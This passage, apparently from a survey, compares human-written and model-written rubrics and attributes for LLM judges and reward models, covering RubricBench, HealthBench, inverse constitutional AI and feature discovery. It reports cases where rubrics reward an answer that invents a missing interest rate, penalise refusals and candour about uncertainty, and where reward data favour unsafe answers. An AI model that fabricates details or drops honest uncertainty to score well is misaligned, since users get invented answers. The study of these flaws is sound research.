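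The model's rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement. It also requires specific software libraries and a specific design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. Under these criteria, the first answer passes as an implementation, while the second fails because it is incomplete, so the rubric penalizes its honesty.

The same thing happens when a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic. Under the model's rubric, an answer that makes up a 3% rate and calculates correctly therefore scores higher than one that asks. In both cases the model's list omits candour, as it did in the earlier example of detail and candour. The safety failures have a similar source. When asked for fetishistic content about a real singer,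 the model turned the request's details into a checklist, and a refusal fails every item.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. The self-generated rubrics in the first table appear to come from a method called OpenRubric, whose prompt asks for a checklist to judge whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives in the original instruction". A model that follows this prompt will write criteria for compliance, which excludes refusing a request or questioning its premise. The annotators had broader guidelines, which listed safety as one of five areas to consider and told them to infer unstated requirements. The experiment therefore changed both the instructions and who wrote the criteria. A model given the annotators' guidelines might have written some of the missing criteria, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

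The SQL case is also less clear-cut than it looks. In a separate analysis of judges' mistakes with human rubrics, Zhang and colleagues discuss the same request and count it as an error that the judge picked an answer whose conversion logic consists only of comments. If this is the same answer as before, the human rubric alone doesn't settle the case.

### Missed and invented criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists themselves, counting how many human criteria each method recovered and how many of its own criteria matched nothing on the human list. They call these unmatched criteria hallucinated.

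| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria recovered | Own criteria unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval recovered the most, and it is also the method that starts from broad criteria chosen by people.

These figures exaggerate the models' failings, because two criteria match only if they accept and reject the same answers. If a model splits one human criterion into two narrower ones, the comparison can count one missed criterion and two hallucinated ones. A long list also inflates the hallucination rate. Human lists usually have about five items, so a 15-item model list that matched each human criterion exactly once would still count as two thirds "hallucinated".

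A criterion that isn't on the human list may also be valid. The reviewer removed anything the two annotators didn't agree on, so a good idea that only one of them had could count as a hallucination when a model proposed it. Zhang and colleagues provide a rough check. They had another language model rate how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, and it gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of model-written criteria and 10.1% of human ones. Model-written lists do contain more unnecessary criteria, but far fewer than the 54 to 76% that went unmatched. This check has its own circularity, since a language model may find criteria from other language models reasonable.

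The accuracy results are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on the matching rule, but RubricBench's pairs are harder than ordinary ones. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on PPE, a collection of comparisons by users of a public chatbot site and one of the sources of RubricBench. Without a rubric, GPT-4o agreed with the users 67.1% of the time, more than any judge in the first table scored without one. A human rubric therefore has less room to improve accuracy on ordinary pairs. If one comparison in five were as hard as those in RubricBench, and both kinds of rubric did equally well on the rest, the overall gap would be about 5 points instead of 27. The gap could be larger during training, when polished answers that miss the point may become more common.

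The human rubrics had other advantages too. Several people worked on each one, and the team tested some of them on further answers, whereas the judge wrote its rubric in one attempt. The human writers were experienced annotators, so the results don't show that ordinary raters would write equally good rubrics.

### Physicians' criteria

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) compared medical rubrics written by Qwen3-14B, a small model, with rubrics written by physicians. They used HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI for which physicians wrote the criteria. Each criterion carries points, positive for what a good reply should do and negative for what it should avoid.

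A physician's criterion counted as missed if its similarity to every criterion on the model's list fell below a threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.2, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of the model's criteria had no counterpart among the physicians'. At 0.1, only 9% of the model's criteria had no counterpart, so the result depends heavily on the threshold.

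Dhole and Agichtein then showed the model physicians' rubrics for similar conversations before it wrote its own. At the 0.2 threshold, the share of missed criteria fell to 41% and the share of unmatched ones to 42%, though the model also repeated itself more. The model could evidently write many of the missing criteria but left them out until it was shown human-written examples from the same field.

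The researchers also had a language model score physician-written replies with each kind of rubric. Scores from the model's unaided rubrics had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from physicians' rubrics, and retrieved examples raised this to 0.55 at best. The replies averaged 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics and −0.04 under the model's unaided ones.

A published example suggests a more mundane explanation. For a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit, the model wrote ten criteria, five of them with negative points. But it worded those five as good behaviour, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment". The score is the sum of the points for every criterion a reply satisfies, divided by the total of the positive points, so a careful reply loses points for being careful. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative points to −17:

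$$\text{score of a reply that satisfies all ten criteria} = \frac{17 - 17}{17} = 0$$

This mistake comes from confusing signs, not from a gap in medical knowledge, and anyone who read the list would notice it. If it is common, it could explain much of the low average.

In the same example, the model's list has real omissions. The physicians wanted the reply to explain what to do about heavy bleeding or a prolapsed umbilical cord, but the model's list covers little beyond warning signs and an urgent transfer. The physicians' list also has flaws. One criterion rewards a reply for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, while another takes points away for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Leaving out either one would still count as an omission by the model.

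### Why rubrics made GPT-4o worse on JudgeBench

In RubricBench, a model's own rubric was always better than none. But Chen and colleagues cite a result in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the JudgeBench benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. They conclude that rubrics below a certain quality do harm.

Shen and colleagues got this result by testing two models that each wrote rubrics and then judged with them. Their JudgeBench set has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

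| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Best refined version | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

A language model wrote all of these rubrics, so the fall to 42.9% doesn't show that people would have done better. The rubrics differed in what information the model had when it wrote them. When GPT-4o saw eight sample answers before writing, its accuracy on JudgeBench was 24 points higher than when it saw only the prompt. Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy in all four columns, so the fall was not limited to one model or one benchmark.

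The judges in RubricBench also wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone, but theirs helped, probably in part because many of the pairs mislead a judge that has no rubric. Even a mediocre rubric directs the judge's attention back to what the user asked for. DeepSeek scored 38.8% without a rubric and gained 19 points with one, whereas Gemini-3-Flash scored 56.4% without one and gained less than two. In JudgeBench, the judge mostly has to decide which answer is right, and a rubric written without working out the solution can help little with that. DeepSeek's rubrics didn't help on science and mathematics in RubricBench either.

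The two studies also differ in how they turn criteria into a verdict. Shen and colleagues check each criterion separately, add up the results, and prefer an answer only if its total is higher. Two answers from the same model will often pass the same general criteria, and a tie gives no verdict. In RubricBench, the judge reads both answers alongside the checklist and then writes an overall verdict. When both answers pass every item, the judge can still choose between them on other grounds, and Zhang and colleagues record a case in which it did.

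### Refining rubrics without people

Shen and colleagues' recursive rubric decomposition produced the best results in the last table. If more than two of the eight sample answers satisfy a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. The procedure then removes criteria that duplicate others or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong one's, and it gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other. Both judges did better on both benchmarks with these rubrics than with no rubric, so model-written criteria can be useful even without human-written criteria to copy.

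When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, accuracy on JudgeBench was 62.3% if all the sample answers came from GPT-4o and 72.4% if they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the idea that a model needs outside input to notice what it leaves out. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the stronger model, so its samples may have contained the right answers more often.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this approach. It generates five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates strong models' answers from weak models' answers, and looks for gaps in it. One way it finds gaps is to have a model write an answer that satisfies every criterion, then ask another model call, which sees the task but not the rubric, what the answer still lacks. Because the new criteria come from flaws in an actual answer, the method can find omissions that asking for a longer list would miss. The paper reports that its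 rubrics rank answers from frontier models 9% more consistently with expert-written rubrics than those from the best competing automatic method. This is progress towards the experts' rankings, but it can't show that a model's rubric is better than an expert's, because the experts' rubrics are the standard.

Both methods use the difference in pass rates between strong and weak models to decide which criteria to trust. For a criterion c, Tkachenko and colleagues calculate

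$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong model's answers} - \text{pass rate of weak model's answers}$$

and delete the criterion if e(c) is below −0.10. Usually this makes sense, because a criterion that weak models satisfy more often is likely to reward the wrong thing. But suppose a strong model asks for the missing interest rate in 20% of its answers to the savings question and otherwise guesses, while a weak model asks in 60%. The difference is −0.40, and the method deletes the criterion that the annotators of RubricBench put at the centre of their list. If a strong model has a bad habit, the filter protects it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their version can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, well-judged uncertainty or a refusal, and recommend switching it off in such areas.

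### Where model-written criteria match people's

The best evidence that model-written criteria are on par with human-written ones comes from clinical note-taking. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied software that listens to a consultation and updates the patient's chart. For each of 823 cases, they used rubrics from two clinicians and one from OpenAI's o3, which saw the same transcript and records. A language model scored ten versions of the chart update with each rubric, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

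In the first four rounds of testing, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's. In later rounds, tau was 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and o3. By this measure, o3's rubric matched a clinician's as well as another clinician's did. The clinicians agreed only modestly with each other, since a tau of 0.4 means that two rubrics put about 70% of pairs in the same order. A disagreement between o3 and one clinician may therefore be no different from a disagreement between two clinicians.

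Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes the software, attribute the convergence partly to a ceiling effect. The median score rose from about 84% to about 95%, which left only small differences for any rubric to rank. Each clinician had picked the best and worst of several notes, and the researchers accepted a clinician's rubric only if it consistently scored the best note above the worst. Checking o3's rubrics in the same way would have been a more direct test, but the researchers didn't do this. Only 3,060 of the clinicians' 5,797 rubrics passed, so experts who can recognize a good note can still struggle to write down what makes it good.

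The task may also suit a language model, because the transcript shows what the note should contain and the criteria rarely need to cover whether to write the note at all. The task is therefore closer to instruction following, where the gap in RubricBench was smallest, than to safety.

Other results cast doubt on human lists as a standard. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve automatic evaluation, and that even items it classed as negative often overlapped with items people had written. Chen and colleagues report that in JudgmentBench, a study of legal work, scores from rubrics had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the quality of the answers, compared with 0.91 for direct comparison of answers. How closely a model's list matches an expert's therefore doesn't establish how good it is. Agreement with people's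 overall choices, which Zhang and colleagues used for their main result, is a better test.

In some tasks, though, the human list defines what counts as correct. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) replaced human-written rubrics with model-written ones in software that grades students' short answers, and the software did not consistently perform as well. In one dataset, the human rubrics assess the number and variety of scientific questions a student asks, while the model's rubrics emphasise depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. The model's criteria would be sensible for many biology exercises, but the teachers had a different purpose, which those criteria could not reflect unless someone supplied it to the model.

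## Attributes derived from recorded choices

Recorded preferences give some evidence of what people want, which a language model has to guess when it writes criteria from the prompt alone. Several methods therefore start from people's choices and look for attributes that would explain them. This can give people more influence than they have when their choices are used only to fit weights, because the choices can also affect which attributes are included. But each method still relies on language models for some steps.

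### Inverse constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start from recorded judgements and search for a short list of principles with which a language model can reproduce as many of them as possible. Their algorithm has five steps:

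1. A language model sees one pair of responses at a time, with the preferred one marked, and proposes short rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that rules with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the rules that are close together.
3. The algorithm keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
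4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the recorded pairs. For each pair, it says which response the rule favours or that the rule doesn't apply.
5. The algorithm drops rules that don't help to reproduce the choices and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by how many choices they get right minus how many they get wrong, and keeps the top few, usually five.

A language model is given the finished list in a prompt with two responses and picks one of them. Language models therefore propose the rules, score the responses and combine the judgments into a choice. Unlike with a rubric written from the prompt alone, the raters' choices can provide evidence against a rule.

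### Preferences that the model does not share

If raters want what the model already favours, the model can reproduce their choices without learning anything from them. Findeis and colleagues therefore also tested choices that contradict the model's defaults. They built three artificial datasets of 30 pairs each and reversed the choices in AlpacaEval, a public set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people.

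| Choices to reproduce | Model | Agreement without principles | Agreement with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers win | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 92% |
| The same choices reversed | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 84% |
| Choices unrelated to quality, such as cats over dogs | GPT-3.5 | 38% | 87% |
| AlpacaEval, majority choices | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, choices reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |

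The results on the artificial data are optimistic because the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs that produced them. For AlpacaEval, they used separate sets of 65 pairs to write and test the principles. When they repeated the reversed test with 324 pairs in each set, agreement still rose from 34% to 61%.

These results count against a strong version of the circularity worry, in which a model can name only the values it favours. One list for the reversed AlpacaEval choices included a rule to select the response that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic", and another rule favoured responses that end abruptly. GPT-4o is unlikely to have named these as good qualities if it had seen only the prompts.

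But the researchers gave the model a strong hint, because one of the two prompts in the first step said that the selection aimed to find bad samples and asked for rules that favour something bad. When they used a single neutral prompt instead, GPT-3.5's agreement on the reversed artificial choices fell from 84% to 63%, with large differences between runs. GPT-4o's agreement on reversed AlpacaEval barely changed, so the stronger model seems to have depended less on the hint.

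Reversed choices are also an easy disagreement to describe, because a model that can describe a good answer only has to negate that description. Reversing all of GPT-4o's default verdicts would have matched 72% of the choices, more than the principles did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary rules may bring out an "opposite persona" that also reverses verdicts on pairs the rules don't cover. Raters whose values differ from the model's but aren't the opposite are a harder case. The artificial dataset about cats and dogs tests this case only where the difference is obvious from the text.

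A scorer can fail to apply a value even when the value is named. Given principles written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 matched only 39% of the reversed AlpacaEval choices.

Models that had seen the recorded choices still proposed some unreliable rules, so testing the rules against those choices was essential to remove the bad ones. When Findeis and colleagues replaced the fourth and fifth steps with a random selection of rules, GPT-4o's agreement on reversed AlpacaEval fell from 66% to 41%, and GPT-3.5's agreement on the reversed artificial choices fell from 84% to 31%.

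In three of six runs on the original AlpacaEval choices, the method's list also included a rule favouring verbose or redundant responses, which few people would write into a rubric. The method found no direct evidence of social or cultural biases, but Findeis and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean there were none. Such biases are subtler and often affect few pairs, so the 10% threshold can remove a correct rule about them. Quite different lists can reproduce the choices equally well, so a good fit doesn't establish why raters chose as they did.

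### Finding differences before naming them

In inverse constitutional AI, a language model proposes every candidate attribute as a plausible reason for a choice. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first find the ways in which paired responses tend to differ, and only then ask a language model to describe them.

They start by converting each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracting one embedding from the other. The result reflects how the two responses differ, but people can't read it. To break it into readable parts, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few reusable patterns. Theirs has 32 patterns and uses about four for each pair:

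$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with about four of the } z_j \text{ different from zero}$$

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two responses, and d_j is a pattern that stays the same for all pairs. The feature z_j measures how strongly that pattern appears in this pair, and is positive if response A has more of it and negative if B does. Training makes the rebuilt difference as close as possible to the real one. Because the network can use only a few patterns at a time, it does best with patterns that recur across many pairs, such as one response using emojis and the other not. This stage does not use the raters' choices.

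Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It makes five attempts at each. To check them, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and says which response fits the description better. The researchers keep the description that correlates best with the feature, provided that the correlation is statistically significant. Finally, they relate each feature to the raters' choices with a logistic regression:

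$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

where ℓ is the difference in word count, so β_j measures the feature's association with the choices at equal length.

### Preferences that nobody had specified

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets. One was Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public site that compares chatbots. In two others, PRISM and Community Alignment, raters discussed values with language models. The remaining four were HH-RLHF, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and a mixture of preference data for the Tulu 3 models. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

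The strongest preference on Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had refused a toxic request and users had almost always picked the other model's answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in the 1,000 strongest cases and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, with no measurable loss elsewhere, so the feature described a preference that a reward model does learn from this data. The problem came from people's choices, and naming the attribute allowed developers to reduce it.

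Raters in HH-RLHF gave a 14-point penalty to answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. The earlier example of detail and candour assumed that raters value candour about uncertainty. If they instead penalise it, the attributes derived from their choices will include candour with a negative weight. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even where it is appropriate.

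Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Chatbot Arena but was the feature raters disliked most in PRISM.

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the responses brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant, for instance when a user wanted outfit ideas for a formal event. The raters were probably objecting to the digression rather than to environmentalism, since three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a developer who added "emphasises sustainability" to a reward with a negative weight would also penalise answers about reducing a household's emissions. The features come from the responses without the prompt,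 so they can't easily separate irrelevant remarks from relevant ones.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with inverse constitutional AI, using the top ten attributes from each on five datasets. Of the 50 attributes from each method, 43 of theirs were statistically significant predictors of the choices, compared with 28 from inverse constitutional AI. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each method produced eight significant attributes. The attributes from inverse constitutional AI tended to be general, such as answering with "creativity and clarity", and on Chatbot Arena they included neither the preference for unsafe answers nor the one for headings and lists. This fits the idea that a model asked for reasons tends to offer conventional ones, but the gap may partly reflect the limit of ten attributes. In a separate study that started with 400 candidate rules, Findeis and colleagues found that Chatbot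 Arena users favour numbered lists.

Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether an explanation matched any of the four features active in that pair. About 60% matched at least one, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore capture some of the reasons raters give, but many explanations matched none of the active features. One rater liked that a response made clear which operating system a design program runs on, while the main feature for that pair concerned an impersonal, analytical style.

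### How much the features capture

Movva and colleagues also compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model that reads the full text, which amounts to the residual test described earlier. They report results for five of the seven datasets, again on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the features' improvement over guessing divided by the reward model's.

| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | Features | Share of reward model's improvement |
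|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for about four features per pair. But on HH-RLHF, the features miss most of what the reward model can predict. The embeddings alone achieve only about half of the reward model's improvement there, so much of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied.

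Embeddings also come from a language model, and they may capture topic and tone, which affect a whole response, much better than a wrong date, which changes only a few characters. Later steps cannot recover an error that the embedding barely captures. None of the seven published lists includes factual accuracy as a general attribute. The nearest is a feature for chatbots that claim they can generate images. In the worked example from the compositional preference model, by contrast, factuality contributed more than any other attribute. The removal of questions with objective answers and the instruction to GPT-5 to describe concrete properties probably explain some of why the lists lack a general accuracy attribute.

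These figures also measure the features themselves, not their names. A developer who wants a readable reward might give the names to a language model and have it score new responses, and those scores would depend on how well the names describe the features. Movva and colleagues report that most names match their features well, but they require only that the match be statistically significant. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of roughly 0.18 would pass. A name that just met this standard would account for about 3% of the variation in its feature, so a model scoring responses by that name would mostly be measuring something else.

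### Model-written attributes against a researchers' list

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, tested automatically generated attributes against the 14 inputs of the compositional preference model. They took 1,000 preferred responses from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from SHP, a dataset of comments that people wrote on Reddit. GPT-4o compared each response with five others and proposed features that set it apart. The researchers removed near-duplicates and rare features. They then built a list one feature at a time, each time adding the one that most helped a smaller language model predict the wording of the responses.

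The researchers scored and weighted the attributes much as in the compositional model, with GPT-4 as the scorer. Accuracy is the share of human choices that the resulting preference model predicts. The win rate is again how often a language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, prefers the preference model's pick to a random answer.

| Attributes | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
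|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' 14 | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| Model's top 5 | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| Model's top 14 | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| Model's top 50 | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

With 14 attributes each, the two lists predicted choices equally well on SHP, but the model's list was 3.4 points behind on HH-RLHF. Even 50 attributes didn't quite close that gap. The HH-RLHF gap is far smaller than the one in RubricBench, but Bravansky and colleagues used ordinary pairs and fitted the weights to people's choices.

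The raters had little influence on which attributes were listed. GPT-4o was given only the responses that raters had preferred, so it described what good responses were like without evidence of what made them better than the rejected ones. It could list a property that both responses in every pair share, which would not help predict which response raters preferred.

The win rates are a poor guide to agreement with people. On SHP, increasing the number of attributes from 14 to 50 raised accuracy by about two points but lowered the win rate by more than 13 points. On HH-RLHF, the five-attribute list had the highest win rate and the lowest accuracy, although the differences in win rate were small. A developer who compared the lists only by the judge's verdicts could pick one that predicts people's choices worse.

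### Rubrics from contrasting responses

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the rejected response as well as the chosen one. A language model assesses both responses on relevant dimensions from a preset list (including instruction following, logical consistency and safety) and quotes passages as evidence. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, then compares the two assessments and writes a few criteria that explain why one response won. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model on 3,000 pairs to write such criteria.

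On three benchmarks, a judge with no rubric averaged 76.4% accuracy. This rose to 79.0% with rubrics from a model trained without the assessment stage, and to 85.8% with the full method. Comparing the two responses in detail therefore helped much more than only asking for criteria.

Liu and colleagues keep a rubric for training only if a language model that follows it picks the response recorded as preferred. This removes some bad rubrics, but with only two options, a rubric unrelated to the choice still passes about half the time. The filter can also remove evidence of what the model fails to detect. If a rater preferred a response for a reason the model doesn't detect, the model is less likely to write a rubric that reproduces the choice, so the filter is more likely to drop that pair from the training data. Some of the recorded choices are also not human, because one source of the pairs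 is UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback.

### Preferences that a dataset cannot measure

All of these methods depend on which responses raters had to choose from. Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, which concern properties that differ between the paired responses, from expressed preferences, which concern properties that predict raters' choices. In their example dataset, the two responses in each pair are either both secular or both traditional, so raters never get to choose between the two, even though they might care a great deal about the difference.

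In the regression, such a property has z_j = 0 for every pair. Its weight β_j is always multiplied by zero, so every value of β_j fits the choices equally well. If the regression penalizes large weights, it will set β_j to zero, as it would if raters were indifferent to the property.

Rare differences cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose a property differs in 1% of 10,000 comparisons, and raters pick the response with more of it in 60 of those 100 pairs. Chance alone would give 50, with a standard error of 5, so the preference is barely detectable. If the property differs in only ten pairs, six choices out of ten are almost no evidence of a preference.

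When similar language models write both responses, the responses may rarely or never differ in many properties. PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations about values, but they produced different kinds of attributes. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for answers with diverse values, and its attributes include optimism, social justice, tradition and respect for authority. On Reddit, where people wrote the responses, the attributes include slang, one-line jokes and personal anecdotes.

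A language model's defaults can therefore shape a reward even if people make every choice and no model proposes an attribute. The residual test can't detect this, but developers can check for it before they pay raters, because Movva and colleagues' method can find and name the differences between responses using only the responses themselves. If an important difference is missing, developers can add responses that vary in that respect.

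## The same attribute scored by different models

If an attribute means whatever its scorer rates highly, a different scorer can change its meaning. Researchers can measure this effect by keeping the attribute's wording fixed and having different models score it.

### Two sets of weights from one list

Go and colleagues made this change in 2023. They fitted the compositional model's weights to the same human choices from HH-RLHF twice, once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5. These are seven of the resulting weights:

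| Attribute | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Ease of understanding | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

The weights on detail and factuality are almost the same whether GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5 does the scoring, but raters seem to like readable answers with GPT-3.5's scores and dislike them with Flan-T5's. Across all fourteen inputs, the rank correlation between the two sets of weights is only about 0.27. Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent except for a few attributes, but the differences on those attributes are large.

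The two models may have different ideas of what "readable" means. But a regression can reverse the sign of a weight even when two scorers nearly agree, because the attributes overlap. Go and colleagues found mostly positive correlations between them. Suppose the scores for readability and ease of understanding have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and correlations of r₁ and r₂ with what raters value. If all three quantities have a variance of 1, an ordinary regression gives readability a weight of

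$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_1 - 0.9\,r_2}{1 - 0.9^2}$$

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.40, readability and ease of understanding each have a weight of 0.21. If a second model scores readability slightly less accurately, so that r₁ falls to 0.35, the weight on readability falls to −0.05 and the weight on ease of understanding rises to 0.45. Raters prefer readable answers in both cases. The negative weight describes only what a higher readability score adds once ease of understanding is accounted for.

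Ease of understanding can't account for the whole shift in the real weights, because its weight and readability's add up to 0.25 with GPT-3.5 and to almost nothing with Flan-T5. Some of the weight may have moved to "considers context", or Flan-T5, a small model, may have scored readability badly. Comparing the two models' readability scores on the same answers would help to tell these explanations apart, but Go and colleagues did not publish such a comparison. The raters' choices were the same in both columns, so a developer can't read the weights as facts about the raters.

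### One notion of quality behind many names

To test how much the separate attributes contribute, Go and colleagues also built rewards from one, three, six, ten and all fourteen inputs, with Flan-T5 as the scorer. Claude 2 again compared the answer each reward ranked best of 16 with a random one. Answers chosen by "helpfulness" alone won 70.7% of comparisons, and those chosen using all fourteen inputs won 74.2%. The standard errors are 3.0 and 3.4 points, so the test doesn't show that the other thirteen inputs helped. Six inputs did best, at 75.4%, but that lead is also within the error.

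Helpfulness has a weight of only 0.037 in the full Flan-T5 version. An attribute with such a small weight can still perform nearly as well alone as the whole list, presumably because the other attributes carry much the same information.

One explanation is that the scorer's overall assessment of an answer affects every score. But good answers may also be good in several ways at once. For example, a full sentence about Java beats "Robots" on detail, relevance and clarity. The test also favours helpfulness, because the prompt for Claude 2 lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" as things to consider before giving a single overall score. Scoring answers that are better in one respect and worse in another would distinguish these explanations, especially if people were the judges.

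*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) instead kept the scorer fixed and changed the wording of the prompt, using 34 criteria from eight datasets with human ratings. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human ratings was 0.414 when the prompt asked only for the quality of the answer, 0.468 when it named the criterion, and 0.469 when it also defined the criterion and described what each score means.

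The general verdict therefore accounted for most of the correlation, while the name added a little and the definition almost nothing. Either GPT-4 Turbo already interpreted the criteria as the annotators did, or it made little use of the definitions. With a correlation of 0.47, its interpretation may still have differed from theirs in ways the definitions didn't correct. Among other models, definitions raised the correlation for the small Llama 3 8B from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered it for Phi-3 from 0.367 to 0.334.

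Go and colleagues found something similar when GPT-3.5 paraphrased all their attribute descriptions. Flan-T5's win rate with the new wording was 71.7%, within the error of the original 74.2%. This suggests that the reward doesn't depend much on the exact wording, but also that developers may not be able to correct how a model scores an attribute by rewording its description.

The halo effect is the influence of a general impression on separate ratings, and psychologists have documented it in human raters since 1920. It is a reason to have people supply or score the attributes only if language models show it more than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of twelve language-model judges of student essays, suggests they may not. Its planned comparison, across different scoring schemes, put the judges at or above the range of trained human raters. But when the researchers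 compared judges and people on the same scheme, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the human raters. The researchers describe the question as open.

A halo effect of the same size could do more harm in a reward from one scoring model than in a dataset scored by many raters. Different raters form different general impressions, which partly cancel out. A single model forms its impressions in the same way for every answer, and training can exploit whatever produces a good one.

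The audit found much larger differences in severity. On essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Yet the judges' correlations with the reference scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in level doesn't affect a correlation.

Whether a scorer's severity affects a reward depends on how developers combine the scores. In the compositional model, a constant difference in severity cancels out when the researchers standardise the scores and subtract one response's from the other's. It doesn't cancel out in a pass-or-fail rubric. Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 8 out of 10 for clarity. A scorer that requires 7 passes only the clearer answer, so that answer earns more reward. A scorer that passes anything above 5 passes both, and one that requires 9 fails both,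 so in either case the two answers earn the same reward for clarity.

When a model scores several attributes together, its verdict on one can also change with the others, even if the response stays the same, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. Adding an attribute can then change the scores on the existing ones. Go and colleagues avoided this by using a separate prompt for each attribute, which takes more computation.

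### Agreement on what a principle favours

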